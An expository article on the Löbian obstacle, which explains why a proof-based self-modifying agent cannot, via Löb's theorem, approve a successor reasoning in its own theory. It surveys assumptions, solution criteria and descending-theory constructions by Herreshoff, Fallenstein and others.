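# The assumptions behind the Löbian obstacle, and which of them each way out gives up

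## The agents, the proofs and Löb's theorem

The Löbian obstacle is a problem in the theory of self-modifying artificial agents. It concerns an agent that acts only after proving, in a fixed formal theory, that the act serves its goal. Before such an agent builds another of the same kind, or rewrites itself into one, it must prove that the new agent's acts will also serve the goal. Since the new agent will also act only on proofs, it would be enough to prove that whatever the theory proves is true. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, implies that the theory cannot prove this general claim about itself. The first agent therefore apparently cannot approve a successor that reasons in the same theory.

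### Where the problem came from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, then the Singularity Institute), raised the problem in a 2011 talk. *So You Want to Save the World*, a list of open problems that the user lukeprog posted on the forum LessWrong, summarizes the talk's argument. An agent considering a radical change to its own decision mechanism wants to be sure that the change will not lower its expected utility, but here current decision theories "stumble over Löb's Theorem".

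According to a summary by Daniel Dewey quoted in the same list, formal proofs were appealing because their reliability suggests that long chains of self-improvement are possible. If an agent rewrites itself a thousand times, with a one per cent chance each time of spoiling its goal, the odds that the original goal survives are about 1 in 23,000. A rewrite that comes with a proof adds no such risk, provided the axioms are true. Long chains mattered to MIRI because it started from I. J. Good's concept of an intelligence explosion, in which machines that can design better machines set off a run of successive improvements. Fallenstein began with this concept when Muehlhauser (2013), in *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, asked for an explanation of the problem and its importance.

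Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked the problem out in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They call an agent "tiling" if it approves a successor of the same design, which can approve another, and so on without end. The announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describes the paper as an early, unreviewed draft of about 20,000 words, though two workshops had refined the research. In the abstract, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff claim technical ways around the obstacle, acknowledge that these only partly address the underlying puzzles, and leave open how a self-modifying agent that reasons with probabilities should decide.

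### An agent whose beliefs are theorems

The formal setting has two agents. The parent, A1, deliberates, and the successor, A0, is the agent that A1 may build or become. Both reason from a set of axioms, T, and their beliefs are the theorems of T, which are the sentences that can be proved from the axioms in finitely many steps. This idealises a good deal, because a real machine would have found only some of the theorems at any moment and would need opinions on many matters that no proof settles.

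The two agents share a goal, a sentence G that turns out either true or false. They also follow the same rule, under which an agent may act only if it has a proof in T that the act either achieves G or leaves the null outcome ∅. The null outcome is the harmless default that results if the successor never acts.

T must be recursively enumerable, which means that a computer program could print every one of its axioms, one after another, even if the printing never stops. T must also prove everything that Peano arithmetic proves. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard axiomatic theory of the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A few of its axioms govern addition and multiplication. The rest are instances of induction: if a property holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every number.

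An agent deliberating about machines needs a theory of whole numbers because programs and proofs are finite strings of symbols, and a fixed code can assign a number to every such string. The number of a sentence φ is its Gödel number, written ⌜φ⌝. Checking whether a string is a correct proof of φ is a mechanical task, like checking a long division, and PA can express such tasks as relations between numbers. So there is a formula Proof(p, x) that holds exactly when p is the number of a correct proof of the sentence with number x. The sentence "there is a number p such that Proof(p, ⌜φ⌝)" then means that φ has a proof from T. Its abbreviation is □φ, and logicians call the same formula with x in place of ⌜φ⌝ the provability predicate. Some of T's sentences about numbers are therefore also about T when read through the code.

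T ⊢ φ means, from outside T, that a proof of φ in T exists, whereas □φ is a sentence of arithmetic that T itself may or may not prove. Most of what follows depends on this difference.

### The three derivability conditions

Löb isolated three properties of the provability predicate that carry his whole argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, they replaced a more complicated set that David Hilbert and Paul Bernays had introduced in 1939. For all sentences φ and ψ:

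1. If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ. Whenever T proves something, it also proves that it does. A proof is a finite object, and T can carry out the finite calculation that checks it.
2. T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). T proves that its theorems are closed under the ordinary step from "φ" and "if φ then ψ" to "ψ". Put the two proofs end to end, add one line, and the result is a proof of ψ.
3. T ⊢ □φ → □□φ. T proves that whatever is provable is provably provable. This is the first condition over again, with the difference that T now proves it as a general fact about proofs.

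The list doesn't include □φ → φ (if φ is provable, then φ), a fourth property that a newcomer might expect to come first. It is missing because of Löb's theorem.

### Löb's theorem and its proof

The theorem answered a question that Leon Henkin had posed in 1952. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem of 1931 rests on a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence equivalent to its own provability. Is it provable, or true, or neither? Three years later Löb showed that every such sentence is provable, and he got there by way of a much more general fact:

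**If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.**

T proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only for those φ that it proves anyway. For example, Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Unless PA proves the conjecture, it does not prove that the conjecture would hold if PA proved it.

Besides the three conditions, the proof needs Gödel's diagonal lemma. For any formula C(x) with one free variable, the lemma gives a sentence B such that T ⊢ B ↔ C(⌜B⌝), so B is equivalent to the claim that B has the property C. When C(x) is "if the sentence with number x is provable, then φ", the lemma gives a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ".

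Now assume that T ⊢ □φ → φ. The task is to derive φ.

1. T ⊢ L ↔ (□L → φ). This is the diagonal lemma.
2. T ⊢ L → (□L → φ). One half of line 1.
3. T ⊢ □(L → (□L → φ)). The first condition, applied to line 2.
4. T ⊢ □L → □(□L → φ). The second condition, applied to line 3.
5. T ⊢ □L → (□□L → □φ). The second condition again, this time on the right-hand side of line 4.
6. T ⊢ □L → □□L. The third condition.
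7. T ⊢ □L → □φ. From lines 5 and 6.
8. T ⊢ □L → φ. From line 7 and the assumption that T ⊢ □φ → φ.
9. T ⊢ L. Line 8 is the right-hand side of the equivalence in line 1, so the left-hand side follows.
10. T ⊢ □L. The first condition, applied to line 9.
11. T ⊢ φ. From lines 8 and 10.

Up to line 7, the argument shows that if L is provable then so is φ, and T can prove this for any sentence φ. The assumption is used only at line 8, to go from "φ is provable" to "φ". T can then prove L, and therefore φ.

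Although L refers to itself, as the Liar sentence does, it is an ordinary sentence about whole numbers, and each line of the proof follows by ordinary logic. The similar sentence "if this sentence is true, then φ" does produce a paradox, because it seems to let us prove any φ at all. With "provable" in place of "true", the same reasoning stalls at line 7 unless we grant the step from "φ is provable" to φ. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove that this step holds for φ can also prove φ itself.

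PA cannot in general prove that □φ implies φ, because its axioms describe the whole numbers but also hold in certain larger structures that it cannot exclude. These structures contain extra elements beyond 0, 1, 2 and the rest. In such a structure, the sentence "there is a number p that codes a proof of φ" can hold because one of the extra elements serves as p. That element corresponds to no finite proof, and φ may be false in that structure.

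Little of this depends on the choice of PA. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the same laws of provability hold for arithmetical theories with far less induction than PA, so weakening T modestly does not remove the obstacle. Arbital's *Löb's theorem*, an entry in an online reference work, adds that the result covers every predicate that satisfies the derivability conditions, whether or not it is the standard provability predicate. A way out through the logic has to give up either one of these conditions, as some systems said to verify their own soundness do, or the self-referential sentence.

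### Gödel's second theorem, and the difference between consistency and soundness

Let φ be ⊥, a plain falsehood such as 0 = 1. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is then equivalent to ¬□⊥, the arithmetical statement that T has no proof of 0 = 1 and is therefore consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proves this sentence, T also proves 0 = 1, so a consistent T never proves its own consistency. This special case of Löb's theorem is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which Gödel proved by a different method more than twenty years before Löb's result.

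The case also helps separate three claims that informal discussions of "self-trust" tend to confuse. The first is soundness for one sentence φ, which is the conditional □φ → φ. T proves this conditional only when it proves φ, in which case the proof is trivial. The second, consistency, is soundness for the sentence ⊥. The third, the soundness schema, consists of the conditionals □φ → φ for every sentence φ in the language, and it implies consistency because ⊥ is one of those sentences.

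A consistent theory need not be sound. Add to PA the axiom "PA proves 0 = 1" to get a theory U. If PA is consistent, then so is U, since a contradiction in U would give a proof in PA of PA's own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Yet the added axiom is false. An agent that reasoned in U would never contradict itself, but it would believe that a long enough search through the proofs of PA would find a proof of 0 = 1. So a parent that knew its successor was consistent still would not know that the successor's acts achieve G. For that, the parent must know that the successor's reasoning is sound, at least for sentences of the form "this act achieves G", and must know this before it knows which of those sentences the successor will prove.

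*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach 2024) applies the argument to belief instead of provability. Read □φ as "the agent believes φ". The second condition then means that the agent believes the consequences of its beliefs, and the third that when it believes something, it believes that it does. Standard logics of belief include both conditions, along with a rule that the agent believes every theorem and an axiom that it never believes a contradiction. By that rule the agent also believes the axiom, so it believes □⊥ → ⊥ about itself. If it can also frame a sentence like L, Löb's argument goes through and the agent believes ⊥, which contradicts the axiom. The standard logics avoid this because nothing in them supplies L. Ahrenbach therefore counts the self-referential sentence as a fourth condition, and argues that a logic of human-like reasoners must allow it because people can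 clearly entertain such sentences. That is open to dispute for people, but an agent whose beliefs are the theorems of T does have such sentences, because the diagonal lemma gives an L for every φ.

Mathematicians who use PA generally believe that its theorems are true, and regard that belief as part of accepting PA at all. Oddly, the agent accepts every theorem of PA but cannot take the further step of believing that they are all true. The mathematician Nik Weaver described the general predicament in 2005, six years before Yudkowsky's talk and without machines in mind. His *Predicativity beyond Gamma_0* attacks the accepted limit on what a predicativist, someone who holds that sets must be built up from below, can prove. Weaver argues that if we can show that a rational actor would accept every statement in some set S, then the actor should be able to see this too and go beyond S, for instance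 by asserting that S is consistent. S is therefore not the complete list of what the actor accepts.

*Nik Weaver's conceptualism and the correctness of the Schütte-Feferman analysis*, an April 2006 reply on a mailing list for the foundations of mathematics, dismissed this general difficulty as largely a red herring in the debate about predicativism. Weaver himself had listed several ways the objection might fail. In one, the actor sees that each statement in S has an acceptable proof but still cannot go from this to accepting them all. Weaver found it "difficult to imagine a plausible set of beliefs" that would block that step. The theorems of PA do block it, if they count as a plausible set of beliefs for a rational agent.

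## How the obstacle is derived, and where each assumption enters

In a small example of the obstacle, two registers that can each hold a whole number both start at 0. The goal G is for the two numbers to add up to 8 and multiply to 12. Reaching G pays $20, leaving both registers at 0 (the null outcome ∅) pays nothing, and writing any other pair of numbers costs $1000. The parent A1 is deciding whether to build a successor A0 that would fill the registers.

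An agent that weighed odds would need to be about 98 per cent sure of a pair before writing it. These agents follow a stricter rule and write a pair only after proving that it achieves G. Most people would approve a successor that follows this rule at once, because it writes only pairs it has proved to achieve G, and what it has proved in arithmetic is true. The parent can establish that the successor writes only such pairs, but not that what the successor proves is true.

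### The derivation

Let a be any action the successor could take, such as writing 3 and 5. In a formula, a stands for the sentence "the successor does a", so a → G means if the successor does a, then G holds. All six lines suppose that the parent builds the successor.

1. The parent may build the successor only if T proves that this achieves G or leaves ∅. The *one-rule assumption* enters here, because the rule for building an agent is the same as the rule for writing to a register. So does the *act-on-proof assumption*, as applied to the parent. The *goal assumption* enters too, since the parent needs a single sentence G to prove.
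2. The successor does a only if it has a proof in T of a → G. This is the act-on-proof assumption again, now applied to the successor.
3. T ⊢ a → □(a → G), for every act a. The parent establishes this by inspecting the design. If the successor's program can send a command to the registers only after a proof checker has accepted a proof, T can prove as much from the text of the program. The *same-theory assumption* enters here, because □ refers to proofs in the theory that the parent itself uses.
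4. If the successor does nothing, the registers stay at 0, which the parent accepts. It remains to prove a → G for every a. The *no-foresight assumption* enters here: the parent does not know which pair the successor will write, so it must cover all of them with one argument.
5. Suppose that the successor does a. By line 3, a → G has a proof in T. If the parent also had the conditional □(a → G) → (a → G), it could conclude a → G, and therefore G. It needs this conditional for every a, which is the soundness schema restricted to sentences about the successor's acts.
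6. By Löb's theorem, T proves □(a → G) → (a → G) only for those acts for which it proves a → G anyway. The same-theory assumption enters a second time, since the theorem concerns what a theory can prove about its own proofs.

If the successor can itself build further agents, "G or ∅" replaces G throughout, and the argument is otherwise unchanged.

T proves by plain arithmetic that the pair 2 and 6 achieves G, so the parent trivially has the conditional for that pair. For a wrong pair such as 1 and 1, T proves just as easily that the numbers do not add up to 8, so the parent must show that the successor will never write them. The natural reason is that T contains no proof that writing 1 and 1 achieves G. But an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so if T proved that it lacked a proof of this one, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem forbids. Although the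 parent knows that the pair is wrong and that the successor writes only what it has proved right, it cannot rule out on these grounds that the successor will write 1 and 1.

The need to cover every act at line 4 also separates delegation from simpler kinds of trust, as Weaver argues in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). Approving one particular judgement by a second agent is easier than delegating to it, because an agent that delegates has to affirm in advance every judgement the second agent might make.

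### A successor with only one act

A smaller, invented example is simple enough to settle completely whether the parent could derive a → G without the soundness schema.

Suppose that the successor exists, that it has one possible act a, and that it acts exactly when T proves a → G. T contains a correct description of this design, so

T ⊢ a ↔ □(a → G).

Now suppose that the parent does find a proof of a → G.

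1. T ⊢ a → G. This is the supposition.
2. T ⊢ □(a → G). The first derivability condition, applied to line 1.
3. T ⊢ a. From line 2 and the description of the design.
4. T ⊢ G. From lines 1 and 3.

So the parent can prove "if the successor acts, then G" only when it can also prove outright that the successor acts and that G holds. In that case, it already knows what the successor will do and is not relying on trust.

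The reason is that a → G is the sentence L from the proof of Löb's theorem, with G in place of φ. Since a is equivalent to □(a → G), the sentence a → G is equivalent to □(a → G) → G.

If the successor's only possible act is to write 2 and 6, T proves a → G by arithmetic, and the parent approves because it has checked the pair itself. If the only possible act is to write 1 and 1, T proves that the act would prevent G. Then a → G holds only if the successor does not act, so it is equivalent to ¬a, and therefore to ¬□(a → G). Like the sentence in Gödel's first theorem, a → G is equivalent to its own unprovability. If T is consistent, T does not prove it, so the successor never acts and the registers stay at 0. The successor is harmless, but the parent cannot prove this in T, with or without the soundness schema.

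That verdict depends on the successor acting *exactly* when it has a proof. In the main derivation, the successor acts *only* when it has a proof, so other facts about its design might keep it from a bad act.

### One closed route, and one that is sometimes open

One such fact is the order in which a successor searches for proofs. The forum post *a simple model of the loebstacle* (a nickname for the Löbian obstacle) shows how much can depend on this order. The post describes an infinite sequence of agents, numbered from 0, that all reason in PA. Each agent can continue, quit or explode. Quitting yields 0 and exploding yields −10. If agent n continues, it gets 2⁻ⁿ plus whatever the next agent gets, so if every agent continues, agent 0 gets 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. Continuing is the best act unless some later agent will explode, in which case quitting is better.

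An agent chooses by going down a list of acts paired with payoffs, highest payoffs first. It takes the first act that PA proves yields at least its paired payoff.

Suppose agent n + 1 starts by looking for a proof that exploding yields some payoff above −10. No such proof exists if PA is consistent, so the agent will not explode. But if PA were inconsistent, the search would succeed and the agent would explode. PA cannot prove its own consistency, so agent n cannot prove that its successor will not explode, or that continuing would yield more than −9. If agent n's list contains any payoff above −9 and no higher than 0, the first proof it finds is that quitting is good enough, so it quits. The parent in the register example is in the same position with respect to the pair 1 and 1.

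Now change the lists so that every agent first looks for a proof that continuing yields some payoff below 2¹⁻ⁿ, which is what agent n would collect if nobody ever stopped. Suppose PA can prove that the lists have this form. If PA proved that every agent continues, it would also prove that continuing yields the listed payoff. Each agent's first search would then succeed, and every agent would in fact continue. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if PA proves that every agent continues, then every agent continues". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that every agent continues. Löb's theorem blocks trust in general, but here it gives each agent the proof it needs to continue, even though the agent uses the same theory as its successor.

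The success is fragile because it depends on the order in which each agent checks its options. An agent can check quitting first if the listed payoff for quitting is positive and small enough, because even if PA were inconsistent, the next agent would only end the chain at 0. But if a check on exploding comes before a correct check on continuing, trust fails. The post concludes that arguments of this kind do not look like a robust foundation for trust in successors. This approach also gives up the no-foresight assumption, because each agent proves exactly what the next one will do.

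The derivation therefore shows only that, if T is consistent, a parent cannot appeal to the general soundness of T to infer "the successor's acts achieve G" from "the successor acts only on proofs in T". Particular facts about a successor may still let the parent approve it, even if it reasons in the same theory. The parent can also approve a successor that is certain never to act, since the rule accepts the null outcome, but that successor would never earn the $20.

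Weaver was more pessimistic about the problem as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had posed it. He thought their constructions were clever but nonstandard in flavour, and that a standard solution was unlikely to exist without a fundamental change to the problem. He did not prove this.

### Three principles and five assumptions

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff trace the obstacle to the combination of three principles that they want a self-modifying agent to satisfy. The Vingean principle is that a parent agent should not need to know exactly what its successor will do. The tiling principle is that an agent should be able to approve a successor built like itself. The naturalistic principle is that agents are parts of the world, so building or rewriting one is an act like any other.

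The derivation above uses five assumptions, which match the three principles only in part.

| Assumption | Lines of the derivation | Matching principle | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act-on-proof | 1, 2 | None | Design choice |
| Same-theory | 3, 6 | Tiling | Design choice |
| One-rule | 1 | Naturalistic | Design choice |
| Goal | 1, 4 | Tiling, in part | Modelling convenience |
| No-foresight | 4 | Vingean | Modelling convenience that stands for a real limit |

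The most important gap is in the first row. None of the three principles requires an agent to act on proofs, and an agent that weighed probabilities could satisfy all three without needing line 5. So the principles generate the obstacle only for agents that already act on proofs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) likewise describes earlier work on tiling as the study of logical agents that must prove that their actions achieve some criterion, and Löb's theorem as an obstacle for those agents.

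Act-on-proof is a design choice because a designer decides what an agent must have before it acts. In the register example, the designer could have the successor calculate the sum and product of the two numbers and write the numbers only if the results are 8 and 12. T can prove that a program for addition and multiplication gives correct results, so the parent could approve that successor without trusting proofs in T. This works because someone has already reduced the goal to a short calculation. Agents that search for proofs are of interest for goals that nobody has reduced in this way.

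The designer also chooses the successor's theory. Reusing the parent's theory is attractive because it preserves mathematical strength at every handover in the chain.

The one-rule assumption is also a choice, and Weaver mentions two ways to depart from it. A designer could forbid the second agent to act, leaving it as an assistant that only proves theorems, or restrict which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. But it is hard to decide which acts a special rule for building agents should cover. A robot that solders a circuit, or a program that writes a file another computer later runs, may be building an agent by ordinary means. The naturalistic principle avoids the need to decide.

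The goal assumption mainly keeps the mathematics simple. It reduces the three payoffs in the register example to two verdicts, acceptable for $20 or $0 and unacceptable for −$1000. That is enough to produce the obstacle, but it gives a parent that follows the rule no reason to prefer a successor that earns $20 to one that earns nothing. The assumption also has the two agents share a goal, which is part of the tiling principle itself. The abstract of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* includes similar goals in what makes the offspring "highly similar" to the parent.

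No-foresight is harder to classify. It is clearly artificial in the register example, because the parent could solve the puzzle itself, find 2 and 6, and build a device that writes only those two numbers. The assumption rules this out by letting the parent's proof mention the successor's acts only in general, as "every act a". The small example can then represent cases in which the parent really cannot do the successor's work. Fallenstein and Soares address such cases in *Vingean Reflection*. They want an agent's reasoning about its future versions to be reliable even if those versions are far more intelligent than the agent is now.

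Demski and colleagues give a practical reason for the same restriction. Nobody can feasibly build a powerful agent by fixing its response to every possible situation in one enormous computation. Realistically, the agent has to do some new thinking when a situation arises, which an earlier version of it will not have done. The earlier version must therefore base its trust on more abstract reasoning about the later agent's properties. This makes the successful chain of agents in *a simple model of the loebstacle* a weak way out, although it is a valid counterexample to the claim that approval is impossible.

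### Four tests for a solution

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set four tests for any proposed solution: indefinite tiling, coherent quantified belief, reflective trust and naturalistic trust.

Indefinite tiling requires a chain of agents that can continue forever, with each agent able to justify building the next. Weaver describes Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's goal as an infinite sequence of independently acting agents, none of which falls below a level of deductive power fixed at the start. Without that minimum, each agent could meet the first requirement by approving a weaker successor, until one was too weak to do anything of interest.

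Coherent quantified belief says that if T proves "for every n, T proves A(n)", then T should also prove "for every n, A(n)". An agent can often verify each instance of a claim without having any general reason for it. Weaver's example is the claim that the first n digits of π contain no run of a hundred 9s. A finite computation could settle this for any given n, but there may be no single reason why it holds for all n. An agent that lacks the general claim in such a case is not at fault, because the requirement applies only when the agent has also proved that every instance is provable.

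Weaver proves that no consistent theory of the kind used here passes this test. Let A(g) be the sentence "g is not the number of a proof of 0 = 1 in T". T can prove "for every g, T proves A(g)" by considering two cases. If g is not the number of such a proof, a finite calculation confirms this, so T proves A(g). If g is the number of such a proof, then T is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(g). If T passed the test, it would then prove "for every g, A(g)", which states that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent T cannot prove this. A proposal that claims to give an agent coherent quantified belief must therefore use that term in a weaker sense or rely on a theory outside the theorem's scope.

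Reflective trust is an agent's trust in its own reasoning. Suppose a machine is allowed to act only once it has proved a sentence A. It finds a short proof that a proof of A exists, perhaps even a program certain to print one, but the proof of A itself is astronomically long. Weaver points out that the machine still may not act until it has completed the search for that proof, which may be infeasible, even though it knows the search would succeed. An agent with reflective trust could act on the short proof.

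Naturalistic trust is the same confidence placed in other reasoners in the agent's environment. In Weaver's version, a machine builds an assistant that proves theorems in the same theory and reports when it has proved A. From the report, the machine learns only that A is provable, and by Löb's theorem it cannot go from there to A unless it can prove A itself. It therefore needs the full proof, which it would have to check line by line, even if it knows that the assistant reasons correctly within the theory. Weaver thinks that a small change to the machine's rule of action would solve the problems of both reflective and naturalistic trust in these examples. The change would not by itself allow the machine to let the assistant act on its own proofs, because the machine would then have to vouch for proofs that the assistant has not yet found.

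## Letting the theory change from parent to successor

Löb's theorem limits only what a theory can prove about its own proofs, so it is natural to drop the assumption that parent and successor use the same theory. If the successor reasons in a different theory T′, the parent needs the conditional "if T′ proves φ, then φ", and the theorem doesn't stop T from proving it. But the successor will want to build agents too, so it needs a further theory that it can trust in the same way, and so does each agent after it. From here on, the soundness schema takes the slightly stronger form "for every number x, if the theory proves φ(x), then φ(x)". Since numbers can code acts, one such axiom covers every act of the successor, as line 5 of the derivation requires.

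The simplest arrangement is a stack of theories. Let S₀ be PA or ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and let each Sₙ₊₁ add to Sₙ the soundness schema for Sₙ. An agent that reasons in S₇ can approve a successor that reasons in S₆. But as Fallenstein and Soares point out in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, it can rewrite itself only seven times before it reaches S₀, where it can no longer approve a successor this way. Extending the stack to infinite levels does not remove the limit. Alan Turing and Solomon Feferman studied stacks indexed by ordinals, which extend the counting numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on into the infinite. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) recall in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism* that, in a rather technical sense, such stacks prove every true sentence of arithmetic. An agent at the first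 infinite level can trust every finite level, but to build a successor it must pick one of them, say the millionth, and then only a million rewrites remain. Every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so the agent can rewrite itself only finitely many times from any starting level.

### A descent without a bottom

Suppose instead that there is no lowest theory. Let T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on be theories in which each Tₙ consists of PA and the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. An agent that uses T₀ can approve a successor that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₂, and so on without end. According to Stiennon, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein proved that exactly one sequence of theories fits this definition, even though it looks circular because each theory's axioms refer to the next theory.

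*Naturalistic trust among AIs* uses a parable to suggest what is wrong with such a sequence. A mathematician has proved a theorem using the fact that the mathematician's thesis advisor proved it. The advisor relied on her own advisor's proof, and so on back through infinitely many people, so nobody has ever established the theorem even though each of them has a proof.

In the sequence of theories, this kind of borrowing leads to a contradiction. The axioms of T₀ and T₁ differ only in the index they mention, so raising every index by one in a proof of 0 = 1 in T₀ should give a proof of 0 = 1 in T₁. T₀ can formalize this argument, so it proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, then so is T₁. Because T₀ trusts T₁, it also proves that T₁ is consistent. T₀ therefore proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent.

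The translation needs care because a proof may use a fact about one particular number, such as that 1 is odd. A slightly different argument avoids the translation. Let B be the sentence "some theory in the sequence is consistent".

1. Every Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, and so proves B. PA can verify this for all n in one general proof, because it follows from the definition of the sequence.
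2. Now reason in PA + B. By B, some Tₖ is consistent. Since Tₖ contains PA and proves B, PA + B must be consistent too.
3. PA + B has now proved its own consistency, so it is inconsistent.
4. PA therefore proves that B is false, which means that every theory in the sequence is inconsistent.

Line 1 depends on PA being able to verify the trust at every level in a single proof. Herreshoff found a way to keep the trust at each level while preventing PA from giving that single proof.

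### Herreshoff's guard, and what it costs

Let ψ(n) be the sentence "n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF", where ZF is ZFC without the axiom of choice. Herreshoff puts this sentence in front of each trust axiom, so that Tₙ consists of PA and, for every formula φ(x), the axiom

ψ(n) → for all x, (□ₙ₊₁φ(x) → φ(x)),

where □ₙ₊₁ means provability in Tₙ₊₁.

T₅ can prove ψ(5) by decoding the number 5 and checking that it is not such a proof. It then trusts T₆ unconditionally. If ZF is consistent, every theory in the sequence can do the same with its own number. But the claim that ψ(n) holds for all n is equivalent to the consistency of ZF, which PA cannot prove, so line 1 of the argument above fails.

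That removes one proof of inconsistency, but a repair also needs a proof of consistency. The following sketch comes from Fallenstein's variation in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, a note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop.

1. Reason in ZF, and suppose that ZF is inconsistent. Then some number encodes a proof of a contradiction. Let n be the smallest.
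2. PA can check that ψ(n) is false. The trust axioms of Tₙ then hold trivially, and Tₙ proves only what PA proves.
3. The numbers below n all pass the check. So Tₙ₋₁ amounts to PA plus trust in PA, Tₙ₋₂ adds trust in that theory, and so on up to T₀. This is just a plain stack with n levels above PA, and ZF can prove that every such stack is consistent.
4. ZF therefore proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent". Turned round, this becomes "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent".
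5. Now step outside ZF, and suppose that T₀ really is inconsistent. ZF could check the contradiction, and by line 4 it would prove its own consistency. ZF would then be inconsistent.

So T₀ is consistent if ZF is, and the later theories are then consistent too. If Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ could prove this by checking the derivation of a contradiction. But Tₙ also proves, by its trust in Tₙ₊₁, that no such derivation exists, so Tₙ would be inconsistent as well. By repeating this step, an inconsistency in any later theory would imply one in T₀.

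The drawback is that every theory in the sequence proves that ZF is inconsistent. Let C be the sentence "ZF is consistent", and add it to each theory. C satisfies all the guards, so Tₙ + C trusts Tₙ₊₁, and PA can verify this for all n. Tₙ + C therefore proves that if Tₙ₊₁ proves C false, then C is false. Since Tₙ + C also includes C, it proves that Tₙ₊₁ doesn't prove C false, and so that Tₙ₊₁ + C is consistent. These enlarged theories form the kind of sequence that the four-line argument rules out, so all of them are inconsistent, which means that each Tₙ proves that C is false.

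An agent with such a false belief can fail badly. Suppose its goal is for a certain button to be pressed eventually. It could build a program that searches through the proofs of ZF and presses the button when it finds a contradiction. The agent would be certain that the program will succeed, but if ZF is consistent, the program will never press the button. This resembles the procrastination paradox, in which an agent puts off its task forever.

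An agent in Herreshoff's sequence still never proves a false Π₁ sentence, whatever it believes about ZF. A Π₁ sentence is a claim of the form "no number has property P", where a computer can check whether any given number has P. If such a claim is false, some number is a counterexample, and PA can verify that it is. A consistent theory that contains PA therefore never proves a false Π₁ sentence. "The world is never destroyed" could take this form, if numbers stand for times and a number has P when the world has been destroyed by that time.

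A recent result implies that no better guard could give the same trust without any false theorem. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, start from the fact that no recursively enumerable sequence of sufficiently strong, 2-consistent theories has each theory proving the 2-consistency of the next. This property is stronger than consistency and weaker than soundness. In an endless sequence of sound theories in which each proved the soundness schema for the next, every theory would be 2-consistent and would prove that the next one was too. So no computer program could print such a sequence. Łełyk and Walsh ask what happens when the definition of the sequence is too complex for a computer to follow, and find that the answer depends partly on how the definition presents the theories. The computable case is the one that matters for agents that must write their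 successors' programs.

*Self-referential theories* (Alexander, 2020) shows that a theory cannot be true if it asserts its own truth outright, correctly identifies the program that lists its theorems, and contains some mild further axioms. A true theory could still assert its own truth if it did not identify that program. An agent could hardly use such a theory, because a parent's trust begins with reading the successor's program and seeing which theory it searches.

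### True theories that trust less

Fallenstein and Paul Christiano kept the endless descent but required less trust in each successor. In their sequence, Tₙ adds a single axiom to PA, ψ(n) → "Tₙ₊₁ is consistent", where ψ(n) now uses ZFC instead of ZF. A proof like the one above shows that every theory in the sequence is consistent if ZFC is. Each added axiom is then true, so each theory is sound.

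The parent now knows only that its successor's theory is consistent. That is not enough in general, as the theory U showed, but it is enough for Π₁ sentences. If the successor's theory proved a false Π₁ sentence, PA would refute it with a counterexample, so the successor's theory would prove both the sentence and its negation. The parent can follow this reasoning itself, so it accepts any Π₁ sentence that the successor proves.

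The parent can now approve the successor in the register example. Suppose the successor writes 1 and 1. It must have proved in T₁ that writing this pair achieves G. But a finite calculation confirms that the successor has written the pair and that the numbers don't add up to 8, so T₁ also proves that writing it doesn't achieve G. T₁ would then be inconsistent, but the parent can prove in T₀ that it is consistent. The same argument covers every other wrong pair, so the parent doesn't need to know which pair the successor will write.

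Fallenstein gives "do not destroy the world" as an example of a goal that stretches over unlimited time. It qualifies if the world is computable and only a bounded amount of computation can happen before any given time. A goal of the form "this will happen some day" does not qualify, because no finite observation can refute it.

Each handover loses some mathematical strength. Tₙ proves everything that Tₙ₊₁ proves, and also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, which Tₙ₊₁ cannot. But the losses are limited when measured the usual way, by a theory's proof-theoretic ordinal, which roughly records how long a descending process the theory can prove must end. This ordinal never rises along the sequence and cannot fall infinitely often, so it stays the same from some point on. An agent that starts at that point can have arbitrarily many successors of similar strength. Fallenstein conjectured that every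 theory in the sequence has the same ordinal as PA, but had not had time to check.

ZFC is not essential either. The guard can instead be the condition that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in T₀. The sequence is then consistent as long as PA, PA plus the consistency of PA, and all further finite iterations are consistent.

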